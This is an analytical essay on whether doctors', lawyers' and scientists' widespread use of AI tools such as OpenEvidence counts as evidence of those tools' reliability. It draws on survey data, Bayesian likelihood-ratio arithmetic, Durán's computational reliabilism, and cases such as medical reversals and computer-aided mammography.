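# Can practitioner reliance count as evidence that an AI system is reliable?

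## The argument from professional use, and what it would take for it to work

The premise of the argument from professional use is that trained professionals (mostly doctors, lawyers and scientists) regularly act on an AI system's output. The conclusion is that the system is reliable, meaning roughly that it tends to be right. People reason similarly about other tools; someone who can't judge a saw may ask which one carpenters buy. The argument is appealing because most patients, clients and buyers can't test a medical or legal system themselves, and counting its users is much easier than running a trial of its answers.

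One of the plainest statements of the argument comes from OpenEvidence (2026), a US company whose AI service answers clinicians' questions with citations to the medical literature. In a press release of 20 July, it announced that doctors had picked its product over all rival chatbots combined. The data came from NOHARM, a study by a research network led by Stanford and Harvard physicians. Most of NOHARM evaluates AI models on clinical cases, but one part was a randomised experiment with 101 board-certified US physicians. In the arm where physicians could consult any resource they liked, they used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of their responses and all other external AI tools together in 19.8%.

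The company drew a general lesson from this, writing that "Revealed preference is the most demanding metric of a clinical tool". Revealed preference is the economists' term for what people show they value by choosing it. The company argued that because doctors train for over a decade to apply evidence to cases, they need only "a handful of queries" to tell whether an AI is good enough for medical work. It added that "Physicians do not return to tools that fail them", and that nobody can buy their daily use or bundle it into a workflow. In the same release, OpenEvidence advised readers to take NOHARM's benchmark results, which score the answers themselves, with a grain of salt, but it gave no such warning about the choice data.

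The choice data are fairly thin. The two shares add up to 42.1%, so at least 57.9% of responses in the free-choice arm involved no external AI tool, and that arm held only some of the 101 physicians. A bigger problem is that the percentages describe what doctors used during a study, on cases the researchers gave them. The argument rests on a claim about whether doctors return to a tool or drop it after it fails them, which the percentages don't measure.

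Others reason the same way, including some with nothing to sell. DataDrivenMed's *OpenEvidence Assessment* notes that physicians chose the product voluntarily, without hospitals deploying it, and concludes that this "tells you something real about its clinical utility". It also says that usage outpaced governance. The Massachusetts Medical Society's *MMS Corporate Supporter* page introduces OpenEvidence, a sponsor of the society, by citing its growth and number of users. *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), from the competitor Doximity, covers 1,315 side-by-side comparisons in which physicians put their own clinical questions to Doximity's assistant, DoxGPT, and to another tool such as OpenEvidence or ChatGPT. When physicians had a preference, they favoured DoxGPT more than twice as often as the other tool.

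Doctors have preferred two different tools, each in data published by that tool's maker. These results don't necessarily conflict, because both tools could be reliable. In 67% of Doximity's comparisons, physicians rated the better answer as nearly the same as the other or only a bit better. But a preference only ranks tools against each other, so the preferred tool could still be wrong too often to act on.

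### How many professionals use AI, and for what

Hardly anyone disputes that professionals use AI a great deal, but estimates of how much they use it depend on what survey researchers choose to count.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 and asked which of 17 AI applications they currently incorporate into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% named at least one. Another 9% were unsure which applications their practice offered, and the AMA included them in a total of 81% under the heading "awareness or use". The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) puts professional use at over 80%, and O'Reilly (2026), in the association's news article *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, calls the 81% a "use rate", but both figures include the unsure physicians.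 The share naming at least one application was 38% in 2023 and 48% in 2024, when the list was slightly shorter, so the growth is large even without the unsure group.

Most of this use is paperwork and reading. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Next came discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%), billing codes and visit notes (28%), and chart summaries (28%). Assistive diagnosis, probably what most people picture when they hear that doctors use AI, was at 17%. The mix may be shifting. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reported on a November Doximity survey in which more than half of physicians used AI daily, increasingly for clinical questions, though they still worried about its accuracy. A study in the medical journal JAMA counted 952,008 US clinicians and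 about 271 million questions on OpenEvidence alone up to June 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) points out that the study could not establish whether the answers were right.

The AMA also asked physicians what would make them more likely to adopt a tool. Validation of its safety and efficacy by a trusted entity, with monitoring over time, was important to 88%. Only 44% said the same about use by other physicians they know, and 48% about a recommendation from leaders in their practice or specialty. Those were the only two of 21 factors that a majority did not consider important. People may well underestimate how much their colleagues influence them. Still, the results are a slight problem for the argument, because it treats physicians' use of a tool as evidence of reliability, and physicians say they give that evidence relatively little weight.

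The results of legal surveys also depend on how AI use is defined. The legal technology company 8am surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals in September and October 2025, according to LawNext (2026). The ABA Journal reported that nearly 70% used general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31% a year earlier. But 42% used tools made for legal work, and firm-wide adoption was 34%. This one survey therefore offers three figures for lawyers' use of AI, the largest about twice the smallest. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports a still higher figure, from a survey of more than 700 lawyers about AI at work.

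How often professionals use AI shows their habits better than whether they use it at all. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), a survey of 506 attorneys, found that 70% of those at law firms used AI at least once a week. The share using it three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. The most common uses were legal research, correspondence, and creating and summarising documents, and a consultant Law360 interviewed described most of this use as "surface level".

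The publisher Wiley surveyed more than 2,400 researchers in 2025 and found that 84% used AI tools, up from 57% the year before. A smaller share, 62%, used them for research and publication tasks, according to Digital Scholarship's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025). Elsevier, another publisher, surveyed 3,200 researchers the same year and found that 58% used AI tools, mainly to find recent research and summarise literature, according to *Elsevier reports* in Cursor, Eindhoven's university magazine. The largest and most recent of these surveys had 10,480 respondents in March 2026. Nearly half reported frequent use for gathering information and editing, and fewer for reviewing papers or deciding where to submit them, according to Springer Nature's *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026).

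### Reliance, trust and reliability

Each of these surveys measures whether people use AI, not whether they rely on it by acting on its output. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents and pastes the citations straight into a brief relies on it completely, while one who looks up every case before citing it relies on it very little, but the surveys count both as users.

Reliance is also different from trust. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) survey the philosophical literature and describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", usually some expectation of goodwill, commitment or responsibility. Someone whose car fails to start may be disappointed, but it would be odd for them to feel betrayed or demand an apology, as a patient misled by a doctor reasonably could. For Durán and Pozzi, reliance includes an expectation that the thing will keep performing as it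 should. A purely behavioural definition suits the argument from use better, because usage counts measure only behaviour. Someone may act on a tool's output while expecting little of it, perhaps because they have a tight deadline.

The Law360 survey shows that use of AI can grow without a matching growth in enthusiasm. Among firm attorneys who use AI three or more times a week, the share who feel positive about it fell from 73% to 51% in a year, while the group itself grew from 27% to 47% of firm attorneys. That means frequent users who feel positive went from about 20% of all firm attorneys to 24%, and frequent users who don't went from about 7% to 23%. Frequent users who don't feel positive therefore account for nearly four fifths of the growth. (This need not mean that individual lawyers soured on the tools, since the newer users may have been sceptical all along.) Feeling positive isn't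 the same as trusting, but these lawyers' top worry was that AI gives incorrect responses, so it is hard to take their growing use as a sign of growing confidence.

Scientists' views look similar. BizPac Review (2026) reported that in a poll of 1,907 scientists by the journal *Nature*, 63% thought the risks of using AI tools to help analyse data and literature outweigh the benefits, and almost 60% believed they would fall behind without AI.

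Reliability is a property of the system: its tendency to give correct outputs on a stated task under stated conditions. It does not depend on how many people use the system, so even a widely used system can be unreliable. Durán and Pozzi give a human example, Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without a medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, and they acted on what she told them. They would have changed their minds had they known she was unqualified. The argument from use works only if professionals are better placed than those patients were to judge what they rely on, and often they will be.

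The words "on a stated task" matter because reliability, like trust, depends on the task. Durán and Pozzi treat trust as a three-place relation in which one party trusts another to do a particular thing. You may trust your physician with a prescription but not with your car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of what doctors ask of an AI system is note-taking, where it is right 99% of the time, and 5% is drug doses, where it is right 80% of the time. Overall it is right about 98% of the time. Its users are happy and keep using it, even though it gets one dose in five wrong. Their reliance on it for note-taking is little evidence that it is reliable on drug doses, and the AMA figures suggest that note-taking and similar tasks make up much of what doctors do with AI. The conditions matter too, since a record on routine adult cases may not carry over to newborns or to the next version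 of the model.

### How much use should change anyone's mind

To ask whether lasting use is evidence of reliability is to ask how much more probable such use would be if the tool were reliable than if it were not. The likelihood ratio expresses this. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence either way. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, takes a simple form in terms of odds. Writing $R$ for "the tool is reliable" and $U$ for "professionals adopt it widely and keep using it",

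$$\frac{P(R \mid U)}{P(\text{not } R \mid U)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(U \mid R)}{P(U \mid \text{not } R)}$$

In words, the odds after the observation are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio.

Someone who knows only that a tool exists might give it a 50% chance of being reliable, or odds of 1 to 1. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reliable tool achieves lasting wide use with probability 0.9 and an unreliable one with probability 0.3. Learning that the tool is in lasting wide use then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3, which makes them 3 to 1 and raises the probability that it is reliable to 75%. In a group of 100 such tools, 45 of the 50 reliable ones and 15 of the 50 unreliable ones would achieve lasting wide use, so 45 of those 60 would be reliable.

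That is real evidence, and anyone who dismisses professional use as mere popularity has to explain why the two probabilities should be equal. But it still leaves a one in four chance that the tool is unreliable, and few hospitals would accept a system that suggests doses on that evidence alone. Someone who initially put the chance that the tool is reliable at 10%, perhaps because the task is hard and earlier tools did it badly, would only reach 25% on the same evidence.

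Defenders of the argument tend to focus on the 0.9, the rate at which reliable tools get used, which almost everyone can accept. People should disagree about the second number, how often unreliable tools also get used, because the result depends heavily on it.

| Chance that an unreliable tool achieves lasting wide use | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 90% |
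| 0.3 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 50% |

With these numbers, abandonment is stronger evidence than continued use. Practitioners abandon a reliable tool with probability 0.1 and an unreliable one with probability 0.7. That ratio of 1 to 7 lowers the probability that an abandoned tool is reliable from 50% to 12.5%.

In the example, "unreliable" covers both useless tools and tools that only just miss the standard. Professionals will presumably drop the useless ones. Suppose the unreliable half splits evenly into near misses, which catch on with probability 0.55, and useless tools, which catch on with probability 0.05. The average is still 0.3, and belief in reliability still ends at 75%. But the chance that the tool is useless falls from 25% to 2%, while the chance that it is a near miss falls only from 25% to 23%. If something like this is right, lasting use is good evidence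 that a tool isn't useless, but it does little to distinguish a tool that is safe to act on from one that is almost safe, which is usually the distinction people need to make in medicine or litigation.

The professionals must also be using the system for the task in question. If doctors adopt a system for its notes, and would have done so whether or not its doses were right, then wide use is equally probable under both hypotheses about doses. The likelihood ratio for "reliable about doses" is therefore 1, or perhaps slightly higher, since a company that does one thing carefully may do others carefully, but it won't be 3.

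### What keeps the second number low

The ratio of 3 depends on professionals filtering out unreliable tools most of the time. In a few sentences of its release, OpenEvidence claims that nearly all the conditions for such filtering are met. These conditions don't have to hold perfectly, but any that fail push the 0.3 up towards the 0.9.

For the argument to work, professionals have to adopt tools because they are accurate. OpenEvidence wrote that daily use can only be earned "one accurate answer at a time", and that it has never paid a physician to use the product. But the Massachusetts Medical Society's page says the service is free for verified clinicians, and Bloomberg Law found that law firms adopt AI mostly because of competition. If a tool can gain users because it is free and fast, or because competing firms have it, then an inaccurate tool can gain users for the same reasons.

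Practitioners also have to notice errors. Arithmetic can test the claim that a doctor knows "within a handful of queries". Suppose a tool is wrong on 5% of questions and the doctor catches every mistake. After five questions, there is still a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that the doctor has seen no mistakes. The doctor would need to ask 59 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, or 299 if the tool is wrong 1% of the time. A handful of queries will expose a tool that is wrong half the time, but for anything better, the filter has to work over months of use, and it works only on errors the doctor recognises.

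Recognising a tool's errors takes a judgement that is independent of the tool. A doctor who already knows the answer, or who sees the patient again next week, can compare the tool's answer with what they know or observe. But if a doctor asks because they don't know, and believes the fluent reply, they have nothing to compare it with. They agree with the tool only because they have adopted its answer, and they would be just as satisfied with a wrong one.

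Finally, professionals have to judge independently of each other. OpenEvidence described adoption as a choice "made independently, hundreds of thousands of times a day", and independence matters because likelihood ratios from independent observations multiply. Suppose one doctor's decision to keep using a tool is weak evidence, with a ratio of 1.2. Ten independent decisions of that kind give a ratio of about 6, and a hundred give about 80 million, which would convince almost anyone. But if one doctor tried the tool and the other ninety-nine adopted it because that doctor had, the ratio is still 1.2. The ratio of 3 in the worked example is much closer to the second case, because the whole profession's habit is counted there as one observation, however many doctors share it.

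## Why lasting use by experts might track reliability

The likelihood ratio of 3 in the example above treats a profession's lasting use of a tool as a single observation. That may be too low, because a tool that lasts ten years has had ten years of chances to fail its users. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that professionals give up a reliable tool with probability 5% in any given year, perhaps because something better comes along, and an unreliable one with probability 30%. If a tool is still in use after $n$ years, the likelihood ratio in favour of its reliability is

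$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.70}\right)^{n}$$

That ratio is about 1.4 after one year, 4.6 after five and 21 after ten. A ratio of 21 would raise a probability of 50% to about 95%.

The history of scientific instruments gives this idea some support. Duede (2022) points out in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that people used lenses for hundreds of years before anyone understood the optics. Galileo kept improving his telescopes when nobody could properly explain refraction, and alchemists tested for acidity with litmus centuries before modern chemistry. None of these users could have explained why their instruments worked, but they would probably have noticed fairly soon if the instruments hadn't worked.

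The calculation assumes that every unreliable tool is equally likely to be dropped each year, which is doubtful. Suppose instead that half of the unreliable tools make errors that users can see, and users drop those at a rate of 55% a year. The other half make errors that users can't see, so users drop them at the same 5% a year as reliable tools. In the first year users still drop 30% of the unreliable tools, as before. But the ratio is almost 2 after five years and still only 2 after ten, because by year five users have dropped nearly all the tools with visible errors, and they drop the rest no faster than reliable ones.

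A bad telescope is visibly bad, since an astronomer can point it at a distant tower and then walk over to check. Where an AI system's errors are that easy to see, lasting use is strong evidence. (Most of today's AI tools haven't been around for ten years, though, and vendors keep replacing the model behind the name, so the count of years partly starts again with each update.)

### Computational reliabilism

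The philosopher Juan Durán's theory of computational reliabilism explains when people may believe the output of an algorithm whose workings they can't inspect. It builds on Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good too, unlike a good cup that a bad machine made by luck.

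In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defines a reliable algorithm as one that gives true outputs most of the time, and holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. "True" means roughly "adequate for the purpose", and "most of the time" refers to how the algorithm would perform over an appropriate range of cases, which may differ from its results so far. People must specify, code and maintain such an algorithm with the help of reliability indicators, which are methods, practices or records that give reason to think an algorithm reliable. These indicators are external to the algorithm's inner workings, unlike the evidence that defenders of transparency look for.

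Durán sorts the indicators into three types:

- Technical performance covers accuracy, error rates, benchmarking, validation against real data, and how well the algorithm copes with a change of domain.
- Computer-based scientific practice covers how well developers have built accepted concepts, theories and expert knowledge into the algorithm.
- The social construction of reliability covers how scientists, other professionals and the public come to accept or reject the algorithm and its outputs.

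Durán thinks good technical performance alone is not enough, and illustrates this with a notorious 2016 study. The computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort more than 1,850 ID photos into criminals and non-criminals, and reported about 95% accuracy. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as a sign that the original result wasn't a statistical accident. Durán argues that they still weren't justified in believing someone was a criminal based on their face, because the network used no theory of crime or evidence about its causes.

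This is slightly awkward for a reliabilist to say. If the network would be right 95% of the time over an appropriate range of cases, it seems to count as reliable, with or without a theory. So the missing theory can only matter as evidence that the accuracy wouldn't carry over to other people's photos. Durán does doubt that the accuracy would hold on a larger and more diverse dataset.

Goldman's version of the theory did not require people to show that the process behind their belief is reliable. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) added the condition that anyone who cites a source of reliability must have reasons for thinking that source reliable. This condition is the part of the theory that matters most to the argument from professional use, because it means that doctors' continued use of a tool could indicate reliability only if there were reason to think that such use goes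 with reliability, which is the point in dispute.

They also call expert knowledge by itself a "rather weak" source for most simulations, because it can be idiosyncratic, and they rank validation and formal checks above it. They make an exception for fields such as climate science, where validation data are scarce and researchers have to rely more on expert judgement.

### Debate, testing and popularity

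The social type of indicator concerns whether communities accept an algorithm, but usage figures differ from the evidence Durán lists under it. That evidence consists of debate, experiment and testing, the replication of results, and other forms of intellectual exchange. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) adds clinical trials and public assessments of new technologies. In all of these, people are trying to find out whether the outputs are any good, and they could conclude that they aren't. A count of users doesn't require any such assessment, since it includes people who never compare the tool's answers with anything.

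The baricitinib case shows how debate can bring out possible risks. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Richardson and colleagues used BenevolentAI, a system that maps relationships between drugs, genes and diseases, to search for existing drugs that might help. They chose baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug. According to the map, it acts on proteins that help the virus get into cells and on JAK1 and JAK2, two proteins that carry inflammatory signals. Favalli and colleagues objected that blocking JAK1 and JAK2 would also weaken the interferon response, one of the body's defences against viruses. Patients might then be more vulnerable to other viruses, such as herpes zoster, and for people with immune deficiencies such an infection could be worse than COVID-19.

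According to Durán, Richardson's group largely accepted the point and continued the research, and further laboratory tests supported their belief in the drug. The debate had narrowed the claim from baricitinib helping people with COVID-19 to it helping those whose immune systems aren't already weak. The number of doctors who had prescribed baricitinib, or of laboratories that used BenevolentAI, played no part in this.

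The case is better evidence for the value of debate than for the reliability of the software. We can learn little from one good suggestion about how often BenevolentAI's suggestions are good, and people are more likely to write about a success than about the drugs that failed.

Sometimes practitioners criticise a system themselves. Durán describes a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk and rated those with asthma as low risk. The statistics were correct, but they reflected the care that patients with asthma had been getting. Physicians expected a prediction that assumed the same care for everyone, so they regarded the system as unreliable. The argument from use needs experts to notice when a system is unreliable, and these physicians did because they looked at a particular output and knew enough to find it odd.

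### Instruments, experts or neither

Duede doesn't think that deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind most current AI, earns trust the way lenses and litmus did. In a physical instrument, a causal process connects the reading to the world. When radiation enters a Geiger counter, a particle knocks loose an electron, which knocks loose more, until the device can detect the charge, and this happens whether or not the user understands it. A deep learning model is a mathematical function, and no such process connects its output to the thing it describes. Computer simulations also lack that causal link, but scientists who rely on them know which equations the program is solving and when the method applies. With a trained network, they can see all the arithmetic without knowing what general rules, if any, it amounts to.

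Relying on a neural network also differs from relying on an expert. A physicist who can't follow a proof can still reasonably believe the theorem, because a respected mathematician proved it and other mathematicians reviewed the proof. Duede cites the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. If a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can inspect them, so the chain doesn't end with such a person.

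Hardwig's point also applies to professionals who adopt a tool because their colleagues did. Their use of it is weak evidence that the tool is reliable unless someone in that chain of colleagues has checked its answers.

Duede also denies that a track record is enough justification by itself. Nobody knows the record of deep learning in general, since scientists don't report most of their failed attempts to train a model. A particular model has a record on its test cases, but two models with the same test score can behave very differently in use, and the world contains more kinds of rare case than any test set. Robertson is more favourable to track records in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), and defends the philosopher Baron's claim that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis for doing so, against Fan, who thinks that opacity rules out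 such trust.

Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in trusting deep learning, but for a new kind of reason, which will come from observing and experimenting on the models themselves. The criticism of test records also arguably helps the argument from use a little. Years of professional work expose a system to strange cases that no test designer thought of, so a good record in practice is stronger evidence of reliability than an equally good one on a test set. But this requires somebody to have written down the system's outputs and what turned out to be true.

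### Measuring professionals and AI together

A recent proposal comes close to admitting professional use as an indicator. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, suggest counting past cases of complementarity, in which a person working with an AI system does better than either would alone. If $L$ is the error on a set of cases with known answers, complementarity means that

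$$L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{human}}, L_{\text{AI}})$$

They assess the doctor and the software working together by a fixed routine, and ask when a patient, manager or regulator may accept the joint answer. If the pair has repeatedly done better than either the doctor or the software alone, that is a reason to think the pair is reliable.

They treat complementarity only as evidence of reliability, since a pair can have either one without the other. If the software never made a mistake, a doctor who simply followed it would always be right, but the two could not do better than the software alone. Now suppose a doctor is wrong 45% of the time, the software 40%, and the two together 35%. They have achieved complementarity, but they are still wrong too often for patients to rely on their advice.

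Complementarity is also much harder to establish than use. Researchers need to know the right answer in each case, and what the doctor alone, the software alone and the two together would have said. Usage figures don't include this information. Professionals who keep using AI may not be getting better results than the AI would get without them. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, which found that people with AI often beat people without it, but on average did not beat the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. On prediction tasks, which include diagnosis, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

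Still, some practices can make use more like a test. Ferrario and colleagues also list, among their social indicators, tracking performance after deployment, reporting incidents, and documenting when users override the system. A hospital that did these things for five years would know much more about its software than one that had only renewed its subscription over the same period.

### Rare but serious errors

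Reliabilists judge an algorithm by how often it is right. The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that this gives too little weight to serious errors. For example, a face-matching program might be right nearly every time but once place an innocent person at the scene of a crime. That error barely changes the program's accuracy rate, but Humphreys thought it should be enough to make people stop calling the program reliable. He called such errors "statistically insignificant but serious errors".

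Durán discusses a case that is a problem for arguments from lasting use. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket went off course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software had tried to store a number for the rocket's horizontal velocity in a space too small to hold it. Engineers had reused that software from the Ariane 4, where it had worked properly, without adequately checking it against the new rocket's different flight path.

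Durán's answer to Humphreys is to ask what caused the error before giving up on the algorithm:

- It may have been a fluke. Users can run the program again under similar conditions, and if the same error recurs, it almost certainly wasn't one.
- Conditions may have changed, as when people in surgical masks confuse a program built for bare faces. Users should then suspend their belief in its reliability for masked faces and can keep it for bare ones.
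- People may have relied on a wrong indicator, which they must replace once a better one is available. Durán puts the Ariane failure here.
- An indicator may have been missing altogether. NarxCare, a system that flags possible drug misuse, wrongly flagged a patient because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán leaves such cases to debate and cross-checking by the relevant community, and admits that this is only a partial solution.

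I think Durán is right that one terrible error needn't discredit an algorithm for every purpose, because reliability is always relative to a task and conditions. But all four remedies begin after somebody has noticed the error. Suppose a medical tool makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 questions, and a doctor asks it 2,000 questions a year. The doctor has about an 82% chance of encountering no such mistake that year (0.9999²⁰⁰⁰). Together, a thousand such doctors would encounter about 200 a year. If they recognise the mistakes and report them to each other, the profession will soon know about the problem. If they don't, most of the thousand will have had only good experiences and see no reason to stop using the tool.

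*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024) raises three further difficulties for the theory, one of which is how the warrant for a method or practice passes to the algorithm that people build or check with it. Durán compares algorithms to microscopes, which people rely on because of the laws of optics, the skill of the observer and a community able to accept or reject an observation, but he leaves open how these confer reliability. The same problem arises for professional use. A cardiologist's training doesn't improve the software, and it is evidence about the software only to the extent that the cardiologist uses it to check the software's answers.

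Alvarado also argues that nobody can assess an artefact's reliability without considering its internal features. Alvarado and Durán may disagree less than they seem to, since Durán's technical indicators already include the choice of architecture and the handling of errors. Errors can still be opaque, however. Durán's sorting of errors by cause partly addresses this problem, but only when people can find the cause. Durán quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who says that when deep learning goes wrong, its users have no idea what to fix.

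### Who answers for an opaque system

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, objects instead that science needs more than reliability. Scientists can't check everything their colleagues do, so they have to trust them to be honest and careful. Such trust only makes sense if the person trusted can take responsibility. Ordinary instruments are compatible with this because somebody understands each of them and can answer for it. In Koskinen's view, nobody can do that for an opaque AI system. One of her examples is a small printed patch that makes image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster. The researchers who designed it could say roughly what it exploits, but not entirely why it works. Koskinen grants that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use opaque systems, but objects that they don't distinguish trust from reliance and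 say nothing about responsibility.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science depends on trust between people but denies that opacity prevents them from taking responsibility for an AI system. Peters thinks Koskinen's replies to an earlier commentary fail, partly because they overlook how similar human and AI opacity are. People can't fully inspect their own reasoning either. Koskinen thinks this matters less for people because scientists must give a public justification that others can check, whatever went on in their heads, and an opaque system may not provide one.

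Peters seems right about at least some cases. Doctors can take responsibility for prescribing drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands because trials have shown what the drugs do. Koskinen herself sees no problem when an AI system only suggests a hypothesis and scientists justify it by other means, which is roughly what happened with baricitinib. If Peters is right, a professional can answer for an opaque tool by pointing to good tests of it, as a certifying body might do for the public, but hardly by pointing to other professionals who use it.

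### Do good practices endure?

Much of the case for lasting use rests on the idea that people keep using what works and drop what doesn't. Durán and Formanek list a version of this idea, "a history of (un)successful implementations", among their sources of reliability. For example, developers simulating a network might build a ring prototype and a star prototype and compare them. The results, including failures, add to a shared body of experience that later developers draw on. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses because its software was badly tested, and Durán cites it among the failures that changed how people write programs. Durán later wrote that visibly successful practices tend to endure, while less successful ones tend to disappear.

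This claim is mainly about developers, who can measure how their prototypes perform, so extending it to doctors or lawyers requires further argument. The success also has to be visible, and Durán's examples of visible success include ease of implementation, which is not a sign of accuracy. Success in one place may not carry over to another. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' judgement.

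Medicine offers a way to test this idea, because researchers sometimes run trials of treatments that doctors have already used for years. Prasad and colleagues (2013), in *A Decade of Reversal*, reviewed every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of these (40%), the practice was no better than a lesser or older alternative, or was worse. Another 138 (38%) upheld the practice, and the remaining 79 were inconclusive. So when researchers thought an established practice was worth testing and got a clear answer, the practice failed about half the time.

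We can't infer from Prasad and colleagues' figures that half of established medicine is useless, because researchers tend to test practices they doubt. They don't run trials on whether to set broken legs, for example. A leading journal may also prefer surprising results to reassuring ones. Suppose researchers test the 100 most doubtful of 1,000 established practices and half of those turn out to be wrong. If 5% of the other 900 are also wrong, the total is 95, or just under 10%. If 30% are wrong, the total is 320, or 32%. Prasad and colleagues' figures are compatible with either total.

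But the reversals show that a practice can last for years among highly trained people without working. Trials exposed these 146, including vertebroplasty, in which doctors inject cement into a fractured vertebra to relieve pain. Patients often felt better afterwards, so doctors' own experience seemed to be good evidence that it worked. In two trials published in 2009, patients who had a sham procedure improved about as much as those who had the real one, which doctors couldn't have seen by giving every patient the real procedure.

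Some errors that AI tools make are easy to see. A lawyer who looks up an invented case citation learns at once that the tool was wrong. But a doctor whose patient recovers after a treatment the tool recommended may not know whether the advice was good, just as doctors who saw patients improve after vertebroplasty could not tell from that alone whether the procedure had worked.

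## Other reasons professionals adopt AI tools

Professionals can also keep using a tool for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. It may save time, cost nothing, bring in money, or come with software that their hospital already owns.

In the worked example, a reliable tool achieved lasting wide use with probability 0.9 and an unreliable one with probability 0.3. If convenience alone keeps most unreliable tools in use, and the second probability is therefore 0.8, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. Someone who started with a 50% probability that the tool was reliable ends up at about 53% instead of 75%, and someone who started at 10% ends up at about 11%.

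That version leaves the 0.9 alone, although convenience should help reliable tools too. Suppose instead that with probability $c$ something unrelated to accuracy, such as an employer's order, guarantees a tool wide use, and that otherwise the original 0.9 and 0.3 apply. The likelihood ratio is then

$$\frac{c + 0.9(1-c)}{c + 0.3(1-c)}$$

This ratio is 3 when $c$ is 0, about 1.5 when $c$ is 0.5, and about 1.06 when $c$ is 0.9. But abandonment is still as strong a sign of unreliability as before, even when people have other reasons to keep the tool. Practitioners now abandon a reliable tool with probability $0.1(1-c)$ and an unreliable one with probability $0.7(1-c)$, so the ratio is still 1 to 7.

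### Time, price and pressure

Saving time is probably the most common of these reasons, and it requires surprisingly little accuracy. Suppose a lawyer needs 60 minutes to write a memo, or 20 minutes to have an AI tool draft it and then check the draft thoroughly. If the draft is wrong, the lawyer starts again from scratch. With an error rate of $e$, the tool route takes $20 + 60e$ minutes on average, which is less than 60 whenever $e$ is below two thirds. A tool that gets 40% of memos wrong still saves this lawyer 16 minutes per memo. The lawyer is being perfectly sensible, but all an onlooker can infer is that the tool is wrong less than two thirds of the time. (A lawyer who skips the checking saves even more time, at least until a judge looks up the citations.)

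Some professionals are also under pressure to work faster. *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (Hughes, 2026) reports on a Doximity survey in which more than 65% of physicians used AI daily or weekly. A fifth said they were already expected to be more productive because of AI, and 42% were concerned that they would be in future. Most expected to earn more if they kept up with the technology. A doctor who has to get through more work in the same day may not feel free to refuse AI, even though higher expectations aren't quite an order to use it.

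Price also affects adoption. A doctor can use a free service like OpenEvidence every day without thinking its answers are worth paying for. Marketing is harder to assess, since good and bad tools can both have large sales budgets. When a vendor advertises its number of users, earlier adoption helps cause later adoption, much as it does when colleagues imitate each other.

The lawyers in the Law360 survey and the physicians Vaidya described have been using AI more while still worrying about its accuracy, which suggests that confidence in its accuracy isn't their main reason for using it. Some of them may be checking everything, which is a good way to use AI, but their use then isn't an endorsement of the tool's accuracy. Revealed preference reflects what people think of a tool overall, including its speed and price, so someone can prefer a tool while doubting its answers.

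### Computer-aided detection in mammography

In mammography, one of these outside reasons, payment, changed abruptly, and researchers later measured the tool's accuracy. Computer-aided detection, or CAD, is software that marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray for a radiologist to look at again. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), radiologists still used CAD for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

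The review *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* attributes the spread to this payment, which Medicare introduced when too few skilled radiologists were reading mammograms. By 2015 Medicare paid roughly $7 per exam for CAD and many private insurers paid over $20, for a total of more than $400 million a year. Payment may not explain the whole rise, because new technology often spreads slowly at first, clinics were switching from film to digital images, and the two percentages cover different groups of women. But accuracy could explain a rise of that size only if radiologists had become far more impressed by CAD in seven years.

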